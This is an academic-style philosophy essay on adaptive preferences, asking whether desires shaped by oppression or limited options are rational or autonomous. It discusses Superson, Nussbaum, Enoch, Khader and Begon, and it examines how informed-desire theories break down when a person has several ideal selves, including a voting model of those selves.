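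### What people say about a woman who stays

Chakrabarty, Feiertag, McCallion and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Preferences*, tested how lay people judge such cases by having them read about a woman who endures domestic violence. The participants were often willing to say that she had adapted to her situation, but they tended to see her attitudes as rational, free and a reflection of who she was. Changing the story's cultural setting did not affect their judgements, but the participants' gender and political orientation did.

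Superson therefore can't assume that ordinary people would find an adapted desire obviously irrational, since they seem to think that someone can adapt to abuse and still be rational. But "rational" can mean several things, and participants might have meant that staying was sensible for a woman with nowhere else to go. Baber would agree with that claim, and Superson could too.

Some participants also tended to blame the woman. Someone who blames her has a motive to think she chose freely, which would make his opinion of her rationality less trustworthy. In any case, the study can show how people use the word "rational", and anyone whose theory departed too far from that use would need to explain why. But how people use the word doesn't settle whether the woman has good reason to stay. If most people in Ruth's community called her rational for refusing college, critics would hardly take that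 as evidence for her choice.

### Whether adapting is a fault

Baber's reply concerns people who haven't really adapted, but Donald Bruckner's "In Defense of Adaptive Preferences" (2009) defends the preferences of many people who have. In his example, Veronica wants to play tennis at the Olympics. After years of practice, she realises that she is very talented but will never be good enough, and she comes to prefer being a local star. Her preference may change without her noticing, as the fox's did. Bruckner thinks this is still a change for the better, because she can now get what she wants, and keeping the old ambition would only make her miserable.

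Elster thought such preferences irrational because people don't acquire them autonomously. Bruckner answers that their rationality depends on how people keep them. In his view, a preference is yours, and so gives you a reason to act, even if you didn't control how you got it. It is rational to keep it if you would endorse it on reflection, provided that you are responding to the options you actually have, not to a false belief about them. A woman who prefers nursing only because she wrongly believes that medical schools don't admit women doesn't meet this condition. If the schools really don't admit women, it can be rational for her to keep the preference, even though the schools are unjust.

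This answer works well for Veronica but less well for the nurse. Bruckner sees the difficulty and agrees with Nussbaum that bad moral and political conditions can stop people from rejecting their limited desires. He therefore adds that adapted preferences count as autonomous only when certain moral conditions are met, such as access to basic liberties and opportunities, so he does not have to approve of the deferential wife's desires. But this addition takes him beyond present or informed desires, because the wife could endorse her preference on reflection and still fail his condition because of her circumstances rather than her reasoning.

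Dale Dorsey argues that adaptation itself doesn't explain why such preferences seem defective. Veronica and the teenager who takes up philosophy have both adapted, and there is nothing wrong with their new preferences. So when we object to the deferential wife's preference, we must be objecting to something else, such as the injustice that produced it or the low value she puts on herself. Dorsey seems right. Adaptation can still give us a reason to check a desire, though not yet to reject it, because people who have given up on something often have false beliefs about it, as the fox did.

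Lemaire (2020) goes further in *Subjectivism without Idealization and Adaptive Preferences*, arguing that these cases count against idealising desires. Lemaire holds that things are good for people because of the favourable attitudes they actually have, and that we shouldn't try to erase or replace attitudes formed under oppression by asking what people would want if they were autonomous. But Lemaire denies that these people's well-being is limited to satisfying those attitudes.

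Leaving actual attitudes in place has an obvious appeal. If we set aside everything the deferential wife wants because of her upbringing, we might have to say that she gets nothing from the company of the children she loves. Her actual attitudes can also show why better conditions would help her. She has other wants besides serving her husband, even if they are weak, and new opportunities might give her more.

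But Lemaire's theory is about well-being, and a person deciding what to do doesn't yet have the attitudes a better life would give her. A social reformer can use the theory to argue for opening colleges to women, but Ruth, at 20, can use it only if she already cares about what she will later want.

### The cases that remain

After these replies, critics can't rely on the example of the fox, because tasting a grape would be enough to correct his desire. Vasanti and Jayamma are doubtful examples too, since both may have wanted something better all along. Veronica has adapted, but no one has wronged her.

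The deferential wife is still a hard case, because she could know the facts and imagine a more equal marriage, yet might sincerely decline one if offered it. Ruth is a second case if she would refuse college even when going caused her no trouble at home, and if a fuller idealisation wouldn't change her mind. Real people may resemble them, but we can't tell how many do from the widows' answers or the survey about domestic violence.

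In these two cases, someone who accepts the present-desire or informed-desire account can condemn the upbringing but can't call the choice irrational. Whether this is a mistake depends on whether a person can be irrational just because she gives herself too little weight. Hume's followers say she can't, and facts about her marriage or her prospects at college won't prove them wrong.

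## Testing a desire by its content or by how it was formed

The deferential wife may know every relevant fact and still put her husband first. Anyone who thinks there is something wrong with her desire, and not just with her upbringing, needs a standard independent of her own desires. Appealing to such a standard is a fourth position, alongside the present-desire, informed-desire and conversion accounts. Some philosophers who hold it judge a desire by its content (what the person wants), and others by its history (how she came to want it).

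### What a person who knew her worth would want

Superson thinks that deformed desires can pass informed-desire tests, so in *Deformed Desires and Informed Desire Tests* she adds the condition that someone who appreciates that she is worth as much as anyone else could rationally adopt the desire. The condition draws on Immanuel Kant's view that a person's worth doesn't depend on her usefulness to others. Superson argues that deformed desires fail this test because of the features that make them deformed. A wife who saw that her interests mattered as much as her husband's would have reason to object to a marriage that served his at the expense of hers.

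This needn't rule out sacrifice. Parfit's person who dies to save several others can believe that his life matters as much as any one of theirs. The deferential wife, by contrast, treats her husband's preference as enough to settle what she should do, even about her own clothes.

Whether Ruth's desire passes depends on why she wants to stay. She may want to live near her family and friends. A woman who thought herself anyone's equal could want that too, and so may Ruth's brothers. Or she may want to stay because she thinks that studying is for men. If she has both motives, we have to separate them. Once she knows the facts, she gives staying 7 and studying 5. If more than two points of that 7 come from her belief about studying, removing them would put studying ahead. The belief has probably lowered her rating of studying as well, so less than two points might be enough. But we can't tell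 from the figures how much of her preference comes from each motive, and Ruth may not know either.

Calling the deferential wife irrational can also seem to blame her for what other people did to her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how she might reason correctly, understand what it means for a person to have worth, and be mistaken only about whether she has it. If so, her upbringing explains the mistake better than any failure of reasoning. Superson can reply that her test is for desires, not people. A woman can reason well from what she was taught and still have a desire that nobody who appreciated her own worth would adopt. That reply is fair to the wife, but it leaves open whether her choice is irrational or only one she would reject if she knew better.

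### A list of things everyone should be able to do

Martha Nussbaum also judges desires by their content, but she does so to work out what a just society owes people. Her list of central capabilities sets out real opportunities to do or be things that a flourishing life requires, such as being well nourished, being healthy and planning one's own life. Begon (2015), in *What are Adaptive Preferences?*, quotes her view that if habit has led someone not to want an item on the list, that preference shouldn't count in deciding what people are owed. An equally habitual preference for having the item should count.

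Nussbaum defends this unequal treatment with an example from India. SEWA, an organisation of self-employed women, made educational videos to show women their options. Nussbaum thinks the videos improved women's preferences, but she says we wouldn't call the change progress if the videos had taught women never to leave home or to accept beatings as their natural lot. In her view, we approve of the new preferences because we already think that self-respect and economic independence are good. She thinks being better informed matters mainly because it tends to lead people to want such things.

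Nussbaum's position looks circular because she hopes that people from many cultures will agree on her list of central capabilities, but discounts the preferences of those who don't value what is on it. She avoids the circle, roughly, by resting the list on moral argument and treating agreement only as further support. But then the disagreement of someone who rejects the argument hardly counts.

Begon avoids the problem by requiring only that people have had an opportunity, not that they value it, before we rely on their rejection of it. This test considers a desire's history as well as its content. Someone who enters a religious order after living comfortably can tell us something about whether comfort matters. A woman who has never had comforts, and whose neighbours think women shouldn't want them, is a less reliable guide, even if she wants the same austere life.

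Nussbaum's list doesn't settle whether it is rational for Ruth to accept her college place. Most philosophers who use the idea of capabilities don't want to force anyone to take up an opportunity. A celibate monk can agree that people should be free to have sex and still give it up himself. Likewise, Ruth can turn down her place even if every woman is entitled to the offer of one. If she adds that women have no need of education, Nussbaum would ignore this opinion in deciding whether to offer places to women, but that is a separate question from whether it is rational for Ruth to accept hers.

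### Examining a desire with the person who has it

Serene Khader has doubts about judging autonomy by either content or procedure. According to Superson, Khader thinks that supposedly neutral procedures rely on a hidden idea of what is good for people, while tests of content are disrespectful of cultural diversity. Khader's alternative is deliberative perfectionism. It is perfectionist because it accepts that some ways of living are better for people than others, whatever they want. It is deliberative because outsiders who suspect that a preference conflicts with someone's basic well-being should examine it with that person rather than decide for them.

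The conversation may show that the outsiders were wrong. Khader points out that a widow who goes hungry to feed her children may care more about them than about herself, or may expect them to look after her when they are grown. An aid worker who saw only how little she ate could easily think she had lost any sense of her own needs.

A development worker might begin by asking Ruth what she would miss if she left and whether she would study if she could live at home. Ruth might then notice a wish she had ignored, or she might persuade the worker that she has good reasons to stay. Neither has to know in advance which will happen. But if they still disagree, the worker has to either accept Ruth's preference or rely on some view of a good life that she doesn't share.

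Mary Barbara Walsh proposes a different kind of test, based on social contract theory, which judges social arrangements by what free and equal people could agree to. Walsh applies this idea both to what causes a preference and to how a person justifies keeping it. Ruth, for example, could test her own preferences by asking whether women with an equal say in the community's rules would have agreed that only men should study. If they wouldn't have, she has some reason to distrust the preference that the rule helped form. Her elders could object that men and women aren't equals in the relevant way. Walsh's test, like Superson's, can't persuade people who reject equality, because it assumes equality from the start.

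### Causes outside a person's control

Elster objects to how the fox came to dislike the grapes, which happened without the fox noticing. Ben Colburn objects only if the process had to be unconscious. The fox could hardly go on thinking the grapes sour if he realised that he thought so only because he couldn't reach them. Luc Bovens looks instead for a conflict between the new preference and the person's other beliefs and preferences. The fox still likes sweet fruit, for instance, and has no other reason to dislike these grapes.

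Like Bruckner, Nussbaum objects to the simpler test because people often adapt without noticing and are better off as a result. Colburn's condition gives a better result for Bruckner's tennis player, since she could learn exactly why her ambition changed and still keep the new one.

Ruth's desire may also pass this test, however. Her elders told her openly that women shouldn't study, and she may know that this is why she doesn't want to. An unjust upbringing can shape a child's desires without hiding anything from her, if she comes to agree with what she is taught.

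A more general difficulty is that every preference has causes outside the person's control. Nobody chooses her parents, her first language or the school she attends at six. A girl from a city who has always wanted to go to university probably got the idea from her family, just as Ruth got the opposite idea from hers. If outside causes were enough to stop a desire from being our own, we would have no desires of our own. Anyone who judges desires by their history has to explain why some of these causes matter and others don't.

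John Christman has suggested asking whether a person would accept the process that produced her desire if she reflected on it. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, replies with an example that Pettigrew also discusses, a woman in a patriarchal society who goes hungry so that her family can eat more than they need. Like Pettigrew's gay man, she may approve of her preference at every level, and she may have no doubts about how she was taught it. Enoch thinks this makes her less autonomous, because the oppression has affected her more deeply.

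If we instead listed causes that undermine autonomy, such as coercion and manipulation, the list wouldn't explain why these causes belong on it and ordinary teaching doesn't. And Enoch doubts that we can say what counts as coercion or manipulation without deciding what is morally wrong.

### Desires that injustice has shaped

Enoch himself proposes that a preference is less than fully autonomous if injustice towards the person shaped it in the right way. The fox whose grapes grow too high has suffered no injustice. But suppose the fox was entitled to some grapes within easy reach, and someone took them away. If the fox then stopped wanting them, his new preference would not be fully his own. Enoch thinks that people who act on such preferences don't direct their own lives, because those who wronged them have had too much influence on what they want.

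This explains why outside causes don't always make a desire less autonomous. Neither girl chose her upbringing, but the city girl's parents wronged nobody by taking her to museums. If Ruth's elders wronged her by teaching her that she mustn't study, her preference for staying is less autonomous than the city girl's preference for university.

Enoch also gives two arguments against relying on content alone. First, we could use unjust means to make someone want something better than she wanted before. Her new desire would have excellent content but still not be fully hers. Second, a woman might go hungry for her husband's sake, out of love, in a place where nobody expected it and no custom encouraged it. Her choice may be unwise, but it seems her own. We are suspicious of the first woman's desire because of the patriarchal setting, and not just because of the hunger.

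The words "in the right way" matter, because a desire can follow an injustice without being tainted by it. Enoch imagines a kidnapper who locks someone for years in a room with little in it but a piano. The prisoner comes to love playing and keeps playing after his release. The kidnapping helps explain his love of the piano, but the fact that it was unjust does not. Enoch admits he has no exact rule for telling the cases apart. He says the injustice has to matter to how the preference forms, and otherwise relies on our recognising a deviant case when we see one.

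That condition may include too much. Suppose Ruth's cousin decides to become a lawyer because she is so angry that the community forbids women to study. Injustice towards her has shaped her ambition, which she wouldn't have if she hadn't seen that she was being wronged. Yet she seems a very good example of someone taking charge of her own life.

Enoch could answer that a person can make a preference her own, perhaps by understanding how an injustice led to it and then endorsing the preference anyway. The cousin has clearly done so. Ruth might do it too, if she came to see that her elders had wronged her and still wanted to stay. But her endorsement must itself be autonomous, and the same upbringing may have produced it. It would count for more if Ruth had spent time among people who saw things differently.

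Enoch also treats autonomy as a matter of degree. The more serious the injustice behind a preference, and the larger its role relative to other causes, the less autonomous the preference is. If Ruth's love of her family would have kept her at home anyway, her preference may be autonomous even though her elders' teaching also encouraged her to stay. This makes Enoch's test less sweeping than it first appears. Still, on a demanding theory of justice, many people's preferences are less than fully autonomous, since few people grew up in a just society. Enoch accepts that result and blames the societies for it.

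### Consent under unjust conditions

Enoch is mainly interested in consent, which can make it permissible for someone to borrow your car or kiss you. He begins with John Stuart Mill, who condemned Mormon polygamy but argued that the state shouldn't intervene because the women had entered their marriages voluntarily. Enoch thinks Mill should have asked how the women had come to want these marriages.

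Enoch thinks consent matters because it matters that people run their own lives. He divides this into sovereignty, which a person has over something when she gets the last word on it, and what he calls nonalienation, which she has when her life follows her own deep commitments. A Mormon woman who freely agrees to become a man's third wife has the last word about her marriage. But if injustice gave her the commitments she acts on, her consent lacks part of what normally gives consent its force.

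Enoch illustrates this with the teenager who gives up composing for philosophy. If she lets you take her musical instruments because she no longer wants to be a composer, you aren't stealing them. But if she lost that ambition because someone lied to her about her talent, Enoch thinks her permission may not have the full force of consent, even if you weren't the liar. If you had no way of knowing about the lie, you may not be to blame for taking the instruments.

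Consent can also cover less than people assume. The Mormon woman may prefer being a third wife to staying single in a community that looks down on single women. She would be choosing the best of her options, and Enoch sees no loss of autonomy in that. But she would have consented only to marrying rather than staying single, not to having so few options. So if Ruth gives up her college place, her elders can't use her decision to show that women in the community agree to go without education.

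Enoch concludes only that a lack of autonomy weakens or removes one important reason against interfering. He says repeatedly that it is not in itself a reason to interfere. He also doesn't think it insults someone to say that her choice isn't autonomous, because the fault lies with the people who wronged her.

### Telling such desires apart

Suppose two women in Ruth's community turn down college, and both say they are happy at home. One has never let herself imagine anything else, while the other has thought about it for months and doesn't want to lose her family. *Dupes of Patriarchy* (*Hypatia*, 2013) argues that Superson and Natalie Stoljar can't properly distinguish between women like these. It describes six ways a person's choice can be related to deformed desires, with different consequences for her autonomy. To know which applies, we would have to find out how she made her decision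 and in what circumstances. According to the paper, Superson and Stoljar rely on generalisations about oppressed women instead.

Superson could reply that two things can differ even when we can't tell which is which, just as two illnesses can cause the same rash. The objection doesn't show that there are no deformed desires or that it is rational to satisfy them, but it is a serious problem for anyone who wants to apply the test to a particular woman. Enoch's test has the same problem, because it depends on what happened in someone's past and how much difference it made. He expects it will often be very hard to know whether a woman has adapted to injustice or is making the best of bad options, and he warns that the inquiries needed to find out may themselves be morally unacceptable.

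Andrea Westlund's test requires less investigation. Westlund thinks an autonomous person is ready to answer for her commitments when someone with a different view challenges them. The challenge can be imaginary, and her answer needn't be sophisticated or one that we like. A woman who says that the Bible tells her to obey her husband can pass if she takes the challenge seriously. On Westlund's view, the deferential wife fails because she can only repeat that deferring is a woman's proper role. Enoch doubts that the most deeply oppressed people would fail this test. If Ruth were clever and thoroughly convinced, she might defend her community's teaching for hours.

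### Disabled people's testimony

Elizabeth Barnes warns that tests of content can lead us to dismiss people who know more than we do. Many physically disabled people say that they value their lives as they are. According to Barnes, Nussbaum's approach treats a physical disability as the lack of a basic good, so disabled people who say this must seem to prefer something worse, and it is easy to treat what they say as a way of coping with misfortune. Barnes thinks we should distrust a preference produced by social wrongs, such as a kidnap victim's wish to stay with the kidnapper, but trust one that comes from a fact about the person herself. We don't doubt a gay man who is glad to be gay just because other people make his life harder, and Barnes thinks we should treat disability the same way.

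Begon replies that Barnes has misjudged what most disabled people lack. Someone can use her senses without having all five. Helen Keller, the American writer who was deaf and blind, described a world of touch that "breathes and throbs with life". Deaf people may lack good schooling or worthwhile work, but often because schools and workplaces are designed for people who can hear. Those who say they are glad to be deaf may still mind being shut out of jobs. If they have the central capabilities, Begon sees no reason to discount what they say about being deaf.

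Begon also distinguishes preferences that are a poor guide to a person's own interests from those that are a poor guide to what justice requires. A kidnap victim's preference not to be released is both, since she would be better off free and is entitled to her freedom. The fox would be better off if he wanted the grapes and could reach them, but nobody owes him grapes. A hungry widow's preference that her children have her food may be a good guide to her own interests as things stand, but it is a bad guide to how a government should distribute food, because she is entitled to enough to eat.

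We can therefore disregard a preference when deciding what people are owed without calling anyone irrational. Suppose some deaf people find that nobody will employ them and come to think that work isn't an important part of life. Begon says this may be a sensible conclusion, but it doesn't show that deaf people, or anyone else, have no claim to the chance of a job.

This answers the charge of insult better than the charge of exclusion. Some conditions, such as severe paralysis or chronic pain, rule out certain central capabilities. If people with these conditions said that a good life doesn't require being able to move or being free from pain, Begon would not let their opinion decide what other people are owed. Begon expects that few would say so. Anyone who did would be told that her judgement about her own life was perfectly rational but didn't count in this decision, which might not reassure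 her.

Ruth formed her preference for staying before college was open to her. On Begon's test, it is therefore poor evidence of what women in her community are entitled to, though it may still be a good guide to what would be best for Ruth. Begon's distinction therefore counts against the charge that Ruth is irrational to stay.

### What an added standard costs

With her equal-worth condition, Superson can criticize the deferential wife's desire in a way that Hume's followers have to reject. But identifying a bad desire this way may require giving up the idea that what is rational for a person depends on what she wants. If the wife already cares about being treated as an equal, a defender of informed desires can point this out to her without the condition. The condition makes a difference only if she doesn't care, even after full reflection, and in that case it applies to her regardless of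 what she wants.

A middle position is possible. Jian notes that some philosophers who base reasons on what people would rationally want also think that rationality forbids desires with certain contents. They may appeal to Kant's categorical imperative, or to a principle against undermining one's own agency. Superson could say that anyone who reasons at all is committed to her own equal worth. The wife's reasons would still depend on what she would rationally want, but this principle would largely determine what that was. Hubin would ask why she has to accept the principle if nothing she cares about leads her to do so. Kant's followers have tried to answer that question, and Superson would need one of their answers to succeed.

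Enoch's test of history avoids this problem because it isn't a test of rationality. He does think there is something irrational about adapting. If someone offered you money to believe that the number of stars is even, you would have a reason to want the belief but no evidence that it was true. Similarly, the fox would be happier if he stopped wanting the grapes, but that doesn't make them less sweet. This fault doesn't depend on injustice, though, and the would-be composer who adapts to her lack of talent can have it too. Enoch says it doesn't make a preference less autonomous. So if injustice gave Ruth her desire to stay, then on his test the desire isn't fully hers, but it doesn't follow that she would be irrational to act on it.

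Enoch's test also doesn't show Ruth what to want instead. If she ignores the 8 she gives to staying, she could use the 7 she would give if she knew the facts, but the same upbringing shaped that figure too. She could imagine what she would have wanted if she had grown up among people who sent their daughters to college, but that woman would have had different friends and perhaps a different religion, and it isn't obvious why Ruth should be guided by that woman's desires. Enoch suggests that an oppressive society may leave a woman with no possible life that is really hers, which would be worse than keeping her from living one.

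## Whether idealised desires give one answer

There are many improved versions of Ruth. One had a different upbringing, another had the same upbringing but knows all the facts, another has lived both lives, and another has thought about the choice for years. Defenders of informed desires usually write as if a person had one ideal self. If these versions would give Ruth different advice, the informed-desire account may have no answer for her.

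That would be indeterminacy rather than ignorance. If you shake a coin in a closed box, one side is up even though you can't see which. But if Ruth's ideal selves disagree and nothing makes one of them the right one to ask, there is no fact about what she would want with full information. Shemmer explains that this matters for Railton's theory because it describes a person's good only as whatever her adviser would want for her. If the adviser has no definite view, the theory doesn't specify what her good is. Shemmer doesn't object if two things are equally good for her, since a theory needn't choose between them.

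Idealised desires could fail to give one answer for four reasons. There may be no viewpoint from which anyone could appreciate all of a person's possible lives. An ideal self's preferences may depend on how, and in what order, she learns about those lives. Several ideal selves may be equally ideal. And their values may not be comparable.

### A viewpoint that takes in every life

To compare two lives, an ideal self seems to need to know what each is like for the person living it. Sobel (1994) argued in "Full Information Accounts of Well-Being" that this makes the ideal-self approach unworkable. Rosati (1995) made a similar argument in "Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good".

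Norlin (1995), in a review of Rosati's paper, compares two kinds of choice. You can try licorice ice cream and then peach without changing your tastes. Choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to other people and a life of resolute obtuseness is different, because you need certain sensibilities to appreciate the first and have to lack them to know what the second is like from the inside. An adviser who could appreciate both lives would have to change character so completely that she would have no settled character on which to base a preference.

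Rosati also doubts that people would care what such an adviser wanted. For example, a man may freely point out his friends' faults. His adviser has to empathise with the friends to understand how much this hurts them. If the man has no empathy himself, he may not care that the adviser wants him to be kinder.

Norlin thinks Rosati has raised awkward problems for the ideal adviser without showing that such an adviser is impossible. He also points out that her argument applies only if the adviser must know everything about the options. We could ask instead what a person would want if she knew everything she was capable of knowing, and Rosati might accept that standard. But Ruth at 20 may not be capable of knowing what it is like to be the graduate who rates studying a 9. If so, the weaker standard could give her a definite answer only by leaving out much of what she needed to learn.

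Anton Tupa, whose doctoral thesis Gwern discusses in the forum article *Against utilitarianism*, thinks an adviser can assess a life by knowing facts about it, without sharing the viewpoint of the person living it. This is plausible for easy comparisons. A reader of Gwern's article compares a day with a good book to a day of being beaten up by angry baboons, and nobody needs to try both to know which is better. Sobel and Rosati have a stronger case when someone's enjoyment of one life depends on caring about things she wouldn't care about in the other. Ruth's choice may be of that kind.

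### The order of exposure and the choice of procedure

Suppose an ideal self tries to get the experience she needs by living the lives one after another. If she remembers the earlier ones, they will affect the later ones. A woman who has already spent ten years in a laboratory can't find out what it is like to spend her life at home and never wonder about science.

Sobel therefore considers an ideal self with amnesia, who forgets each life before starting the next and gets all her memories back at the end. He thinks this fails too, for reasons that crazy88 and a co-author summarise in another forum article. Suddenly remembering a life from a very different point of view may be nothing like living it, so the ideal self may still misjudge it. The process might also drive her insane. We could require her to stay sane, but perhaps anyone similar enough to the actual person to advise that person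 would go insane.

Sobel also worries that an ideal self used to perfection would see an ordinary life as we would see our own after severe brain damage. Because of the contrast with what she had known, she might decide that the actual person would be better off dead, even if the ordinary life was a good one.

Sobel's ice-cream tester can avoid such effects by varying the order of the flavours, but the effects of ten years in a community are harder to remove. If Ruth's ideal self lived first at home and then at college, she might rate staying 1 and studying 9, as the graduate does. In the opposite order, she might rate them 8 and 2. We could average the results, but someone choosing between ten lives could live them in more than three million orders, and we would have to decide how much each order counts. How Ruth learns about a life also matters, since she might respond differently to a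 table of graduates' incomes than to a week with one graduate.

Gwern replies that we may allow an ideal self to make mistakes, as any real judge does. Stephen Campbell similarly suggests that the ideal self could compare lives in pairs and rank them accurately, though not with perfect precision. These replies are less helpful to someone who thinks a life is better *because* the ideal self would prefer it, since on that view there is nothing for her to be mistaken about.

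We have to settle more than the order of exposure. We could give a person more facts, more time to think, a better imagination or the character she wishes she had, and these procedures could lead to different desires. Carlsmith's essay *On the limits of idealized values* discusses this problem for the view that something is valuable for a person if and only if, and because, she would have certain attitudes towards it under ideal conditions. Letting the ideal self choose the procedure doesn't help, because we need a procedure to determine who she is. If two procedures produce different ideal selves, each self might recommend the procedure that produced her.

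### Greenie and the options that idealisation adds

Joshua Gert has suggested that theories based on desire should leave people with fewer rational options than theories based on objective values. Perhaps we can weigh a person's desires by their strength, while it may be impossible to weigh justice against beauty on one scale. In *Too many cooks*, Horne (2022) argues that this advantage disappears once we idealise the desires.

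Idealisation removes some options, such as a career in sport for someone who would find the training boring, but it also adds others. If you have never heard of kiwi fruit but would love it, most defenders of informed desires would say you have some reason to try it. The same goes for Morris dancing, and for careers and countries you have never considered.

Adding an option doesn't by itself make the answer less determinate. If the kiwi turned out to be much better than every other fruit, your choice would be easier than before. Horne's argument depends on many new options being added with none clearly best, which is more likely when choosing between whole lives than between fruits.

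In Horne's main example, Greenie wants health, happiness, interesting work and good relationships, as most people do, and has a very strong desire to protect the environment. She might do equally well as a conservationist in Rangat, a marine biologist in Port-aux-Français, a climate scientist in New York or a green-technology investment banker in Brussels. But she might also find purpose, friendship and intellectual challenge in blowing up coal-fired power stations, or in leading a cult that wants humanity to die out. Someone who believes in objective values can exclude these lives as wrong. But if only Greenie's informed desires count, and such a life would fit them, it seems to remain an option.

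Perhaps one ideal self could appreciate all these lives and find them equally attractive, but then she couldn't advise Greenie which to choose. Otherwise Greenie has several ideal selves, each with a different idea of what would be best. The conservationist would be horrified by the terrorist's violence, and the terrorist would despise the conservationist's comfortable life. Both have full information and coherent desires, and both developed from Greenie.

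So far, each ideal self is assumed to keep as many of Greenie's desires as possible, but Horne sees no obvious reason to require that. If the banker ruins her health but does an enormous amount for the environment, it may be rational for Greenie to make that trade, even though she now cares about her health. And if an ideal self may give up some of Greenie's desires to satisfy others better, there can be many more ideal selves. In a different example from Shemmer, a person's fully informed self undergoes a religious conversion that the information permits but doesn't require, so an equally informed self might not convert.

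A defender of informed desires could insist that nobody who fully understood what it is like to be a victim would want to bomb anything. That may be true of Greenie, but showing that it is true of everyone would require defending something like Smith's claim that all fully rational people would agree.

### Ties and incomparable lives

Greenie's choice could have a determinate answer even if Greenie's ideal selves disagree, if we could add up how much each life means to each of them. But adding these up requires a common scale, which is as hard to find for the terrorist and the conservationist as for Ruth at 20 and Ruth at 30. Sobel also points out that a person has a different ideal self at each age, so the number of selves to consider depends on how finely we divide the person's life.

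Even a single ideal self might be unable to compare two lives, which is different from finding them equally good. If marine biology and conservation were equally good for her, a slightly higher salary in marine biology would make her prefer it. If she still had no preference, the two lives weren't equally good, although neither was better than the other. Philosophers often call such options incomparable.

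One of Gwern's readers, torekp, doesn't think this counts against informed desires. A good definition of baldness shouldn't draw a sharp line between two heads that differ by a few hairs. Likewise, if some of your ideal selves recommend one life and others recommend another, it may be true that you can't rank the two. That seems reasonable as a claim about well-being, but it is harder to accept in a theory of rational choice, because Greenie still has to decide which job to apply for.

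### Keeping the ideal self closest to the actual one

One way to choose between ideal selves is to trust the one who is most like the actual person. Scientists with two equally good theories sometimes prefer the one that requires fewer changes to what they already believe. Similarly, Greenie could follow the ideal self who keeps most of her present values, which would probably exclude the terrorist. That self's advice would also be easier for her to understand and accept.

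Horne objects that we don't know how to measure closeness. We could count how many desires an ideal self keeps, or consider how strong they are or how long Greenie has had them. An ideal self who keeps her single strongest desire may be closest by one measure and furthest by another. Even if we agreed on a measure, two ideal selves might be equally close.

Horne also asks why it should matter how closely an ideal self resembles the actual person. We idealise people's desires because we don't trust the ones they have, so it would be odd to prefer an ideal self for resembling someone whose judgement we don't trust. Each ideal self is the same person with better information and reasoning, and Horne thinks none is more that person than the others.

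This last objection seems too quick. The labourer whose ideal self loves mathematics can agree that the mathematician is a version of him and still doubt that he should spend his evenings proving theorems. The ideal self's closeness to the actual person matters to anyone who shares Railton's concern that a person's good must engage her. But it matters because her present desires have some authority, and we need an ideal self less as we give those desires more authority.

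### Letting the ideal selves vote

If no ideal self has a better claim than the others, perhaps Greenie should do what most of them want. Horne calls this the democratic solution. The simplest version gives each self one vote for her favourite option. But the winner can be an option that would lose a one-on-one majority vote against every other option. There may also be a tie when there are many selves and many careers.

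The selves could rank their options instead. Call marine biology A, climate science B and green investment C, and suppose that three selves rank them from best to worst. One ranks them ABC, another BCA and the third CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Whichever career Greenie chooses, a majority of her ideal selves would rather she had chosen a different one. The Marquis de Condorcet described majority cycles of this kind in the eighteenth century.

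The Borda count gives each option points based on its place in each ranking. With three options, an option gets two points for each first place, one for each second place and none for each third place.

| Ranking | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| BCA | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| CAB | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 3 | 3 | 3 |

All three options get 3 points, so Greenie still has no answer.

When the Borda count produces a winner, the result can depend on which options we include. Suppose three ideal selves rank the careers ABC and two rank them BCA. B wins with 7 points, A gets 6 and C gets 2. Without C, A beats B by three votes to two. So by this method Greenie should choose climate science (B) if C is available and marine biology (A) if it isn't, even though none of the selves ranks C first. Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more options, no way of combining individual rankings into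 a group ranking can satisfy a few conditions that most people would find reasonable.

We also have to decide which ideal selves get a vote. Horne suggests that a person has one ideal self for each consistent set of desires from which one could be constructed. Suppose Greenie's only desires are to protect nature and to earn money. She can start from either desire or from both, so she has three ideal selves, of whom two care about nature and two care about money. If we instead describe her love of nature as three desires, for rivers, forests and seas, she has 15 ideal selves, of whom 14 care about some part of nature and 8 care about money. Nature now has a large majority, although only our description of her desires has changed.

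Horne expects that experts on voting could solve the technical problems, and that extreme options such as terrorism would usually lose to moderate ones. Horne thinks the more serious objection is that nobody could work out the result in time to act on it, or perhaps at all. If someone told Greenie that climate science had won, she might also learn that her ideal selves had voted for it for conflicting reasons. The result could easily leave her unmoved, although one attraction of basing reasons on desires was that such reasons can move people.

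crazy88 and the co-author defend a similar proposal, in which several versions of a person form a parliament and bargain as well as vote. They offer it as a way for an AI system to find out roughly what someone values, not as a definition of what is good for her. Used like that, a parliament can be helpful even if it sometimes ends in deadlock, just as you might ask five sensible friends for advice. But a defender of the informed-desire account needs the result to settle what is rational for Greenie, and for that it matters who votes and by what method.

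### Letting the actual self choose

Horne prefers to let the actual person decide which ideal self to trust. If Greenie could look over all her ideal selves at once, which is impossible, she would choose one of them. On this view, she has reason to do whatever that self would want her to do. Horne compares this ideal self to a trustee, who looks after someone's interests rather than just carrying out her instructions.

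Greenie would be choosing a whole outlook and plan of life. She might be drawn to the climate scientist because that life is familiar, or she might see the terrorist and suddenly realise that this is what she has always wanted. Horne thinks people already reason somewhat like this when they choose a role model, or turn down a powerful job because they don't want to become the sort of person who would succeed in it.

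Someone might object that the choice then doesn't constrain Greenie. If she chooses the biologist and the next day starts living like the banker, she is still following an ideal self. Horne answers that her ideal selves have changed overnight, because she now has a commitment to biology and perhaps a deposit on a flat in Port-aux-Français. Switching is a mistake unless the improved version of Greenie as she is now would still switch after taking all that into account.

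It may seem strange to give the final decision to the poorly informed person whose desires needed improving. Horne replies that she can't choose badly, because every candidate is a fully informed and coherent self. This is a fair reply if the candidates are equally good. But Horne admits that the solution works only if there is a fact about which ideal self the actual person would choose. Greenie might choose the terrorist after reading about an oil spill and the biologist when she is in a good mood. Her choice might also depend on the order in which she met the candidates, in which case she would face the same problem as Sobel's ideal self.

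Carlsmith also lets the actual person decide, but doesn't look for a hidden fact about whom she would choose. Her hypothetical selves have only as much authority over her values as she gives them. She can still be wrong about how to get what she values. But Carlsmith thinks she can't spend her life trying to approximate the person she would become, and at some point has to create herself. This is probably good advice for Greenie, but it means giving up the idea that her informed desires had already settled what she should do.

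### Agreement between ideal selves

A more cautious defender of informed desires could rely only on what all of a person's ideal selves agree about. Every version of Greenie who still cares about nature would tell her not to manage a company that dumps waste in rivers. They disagree about conservation and marine biology, so on this approach neither is better.

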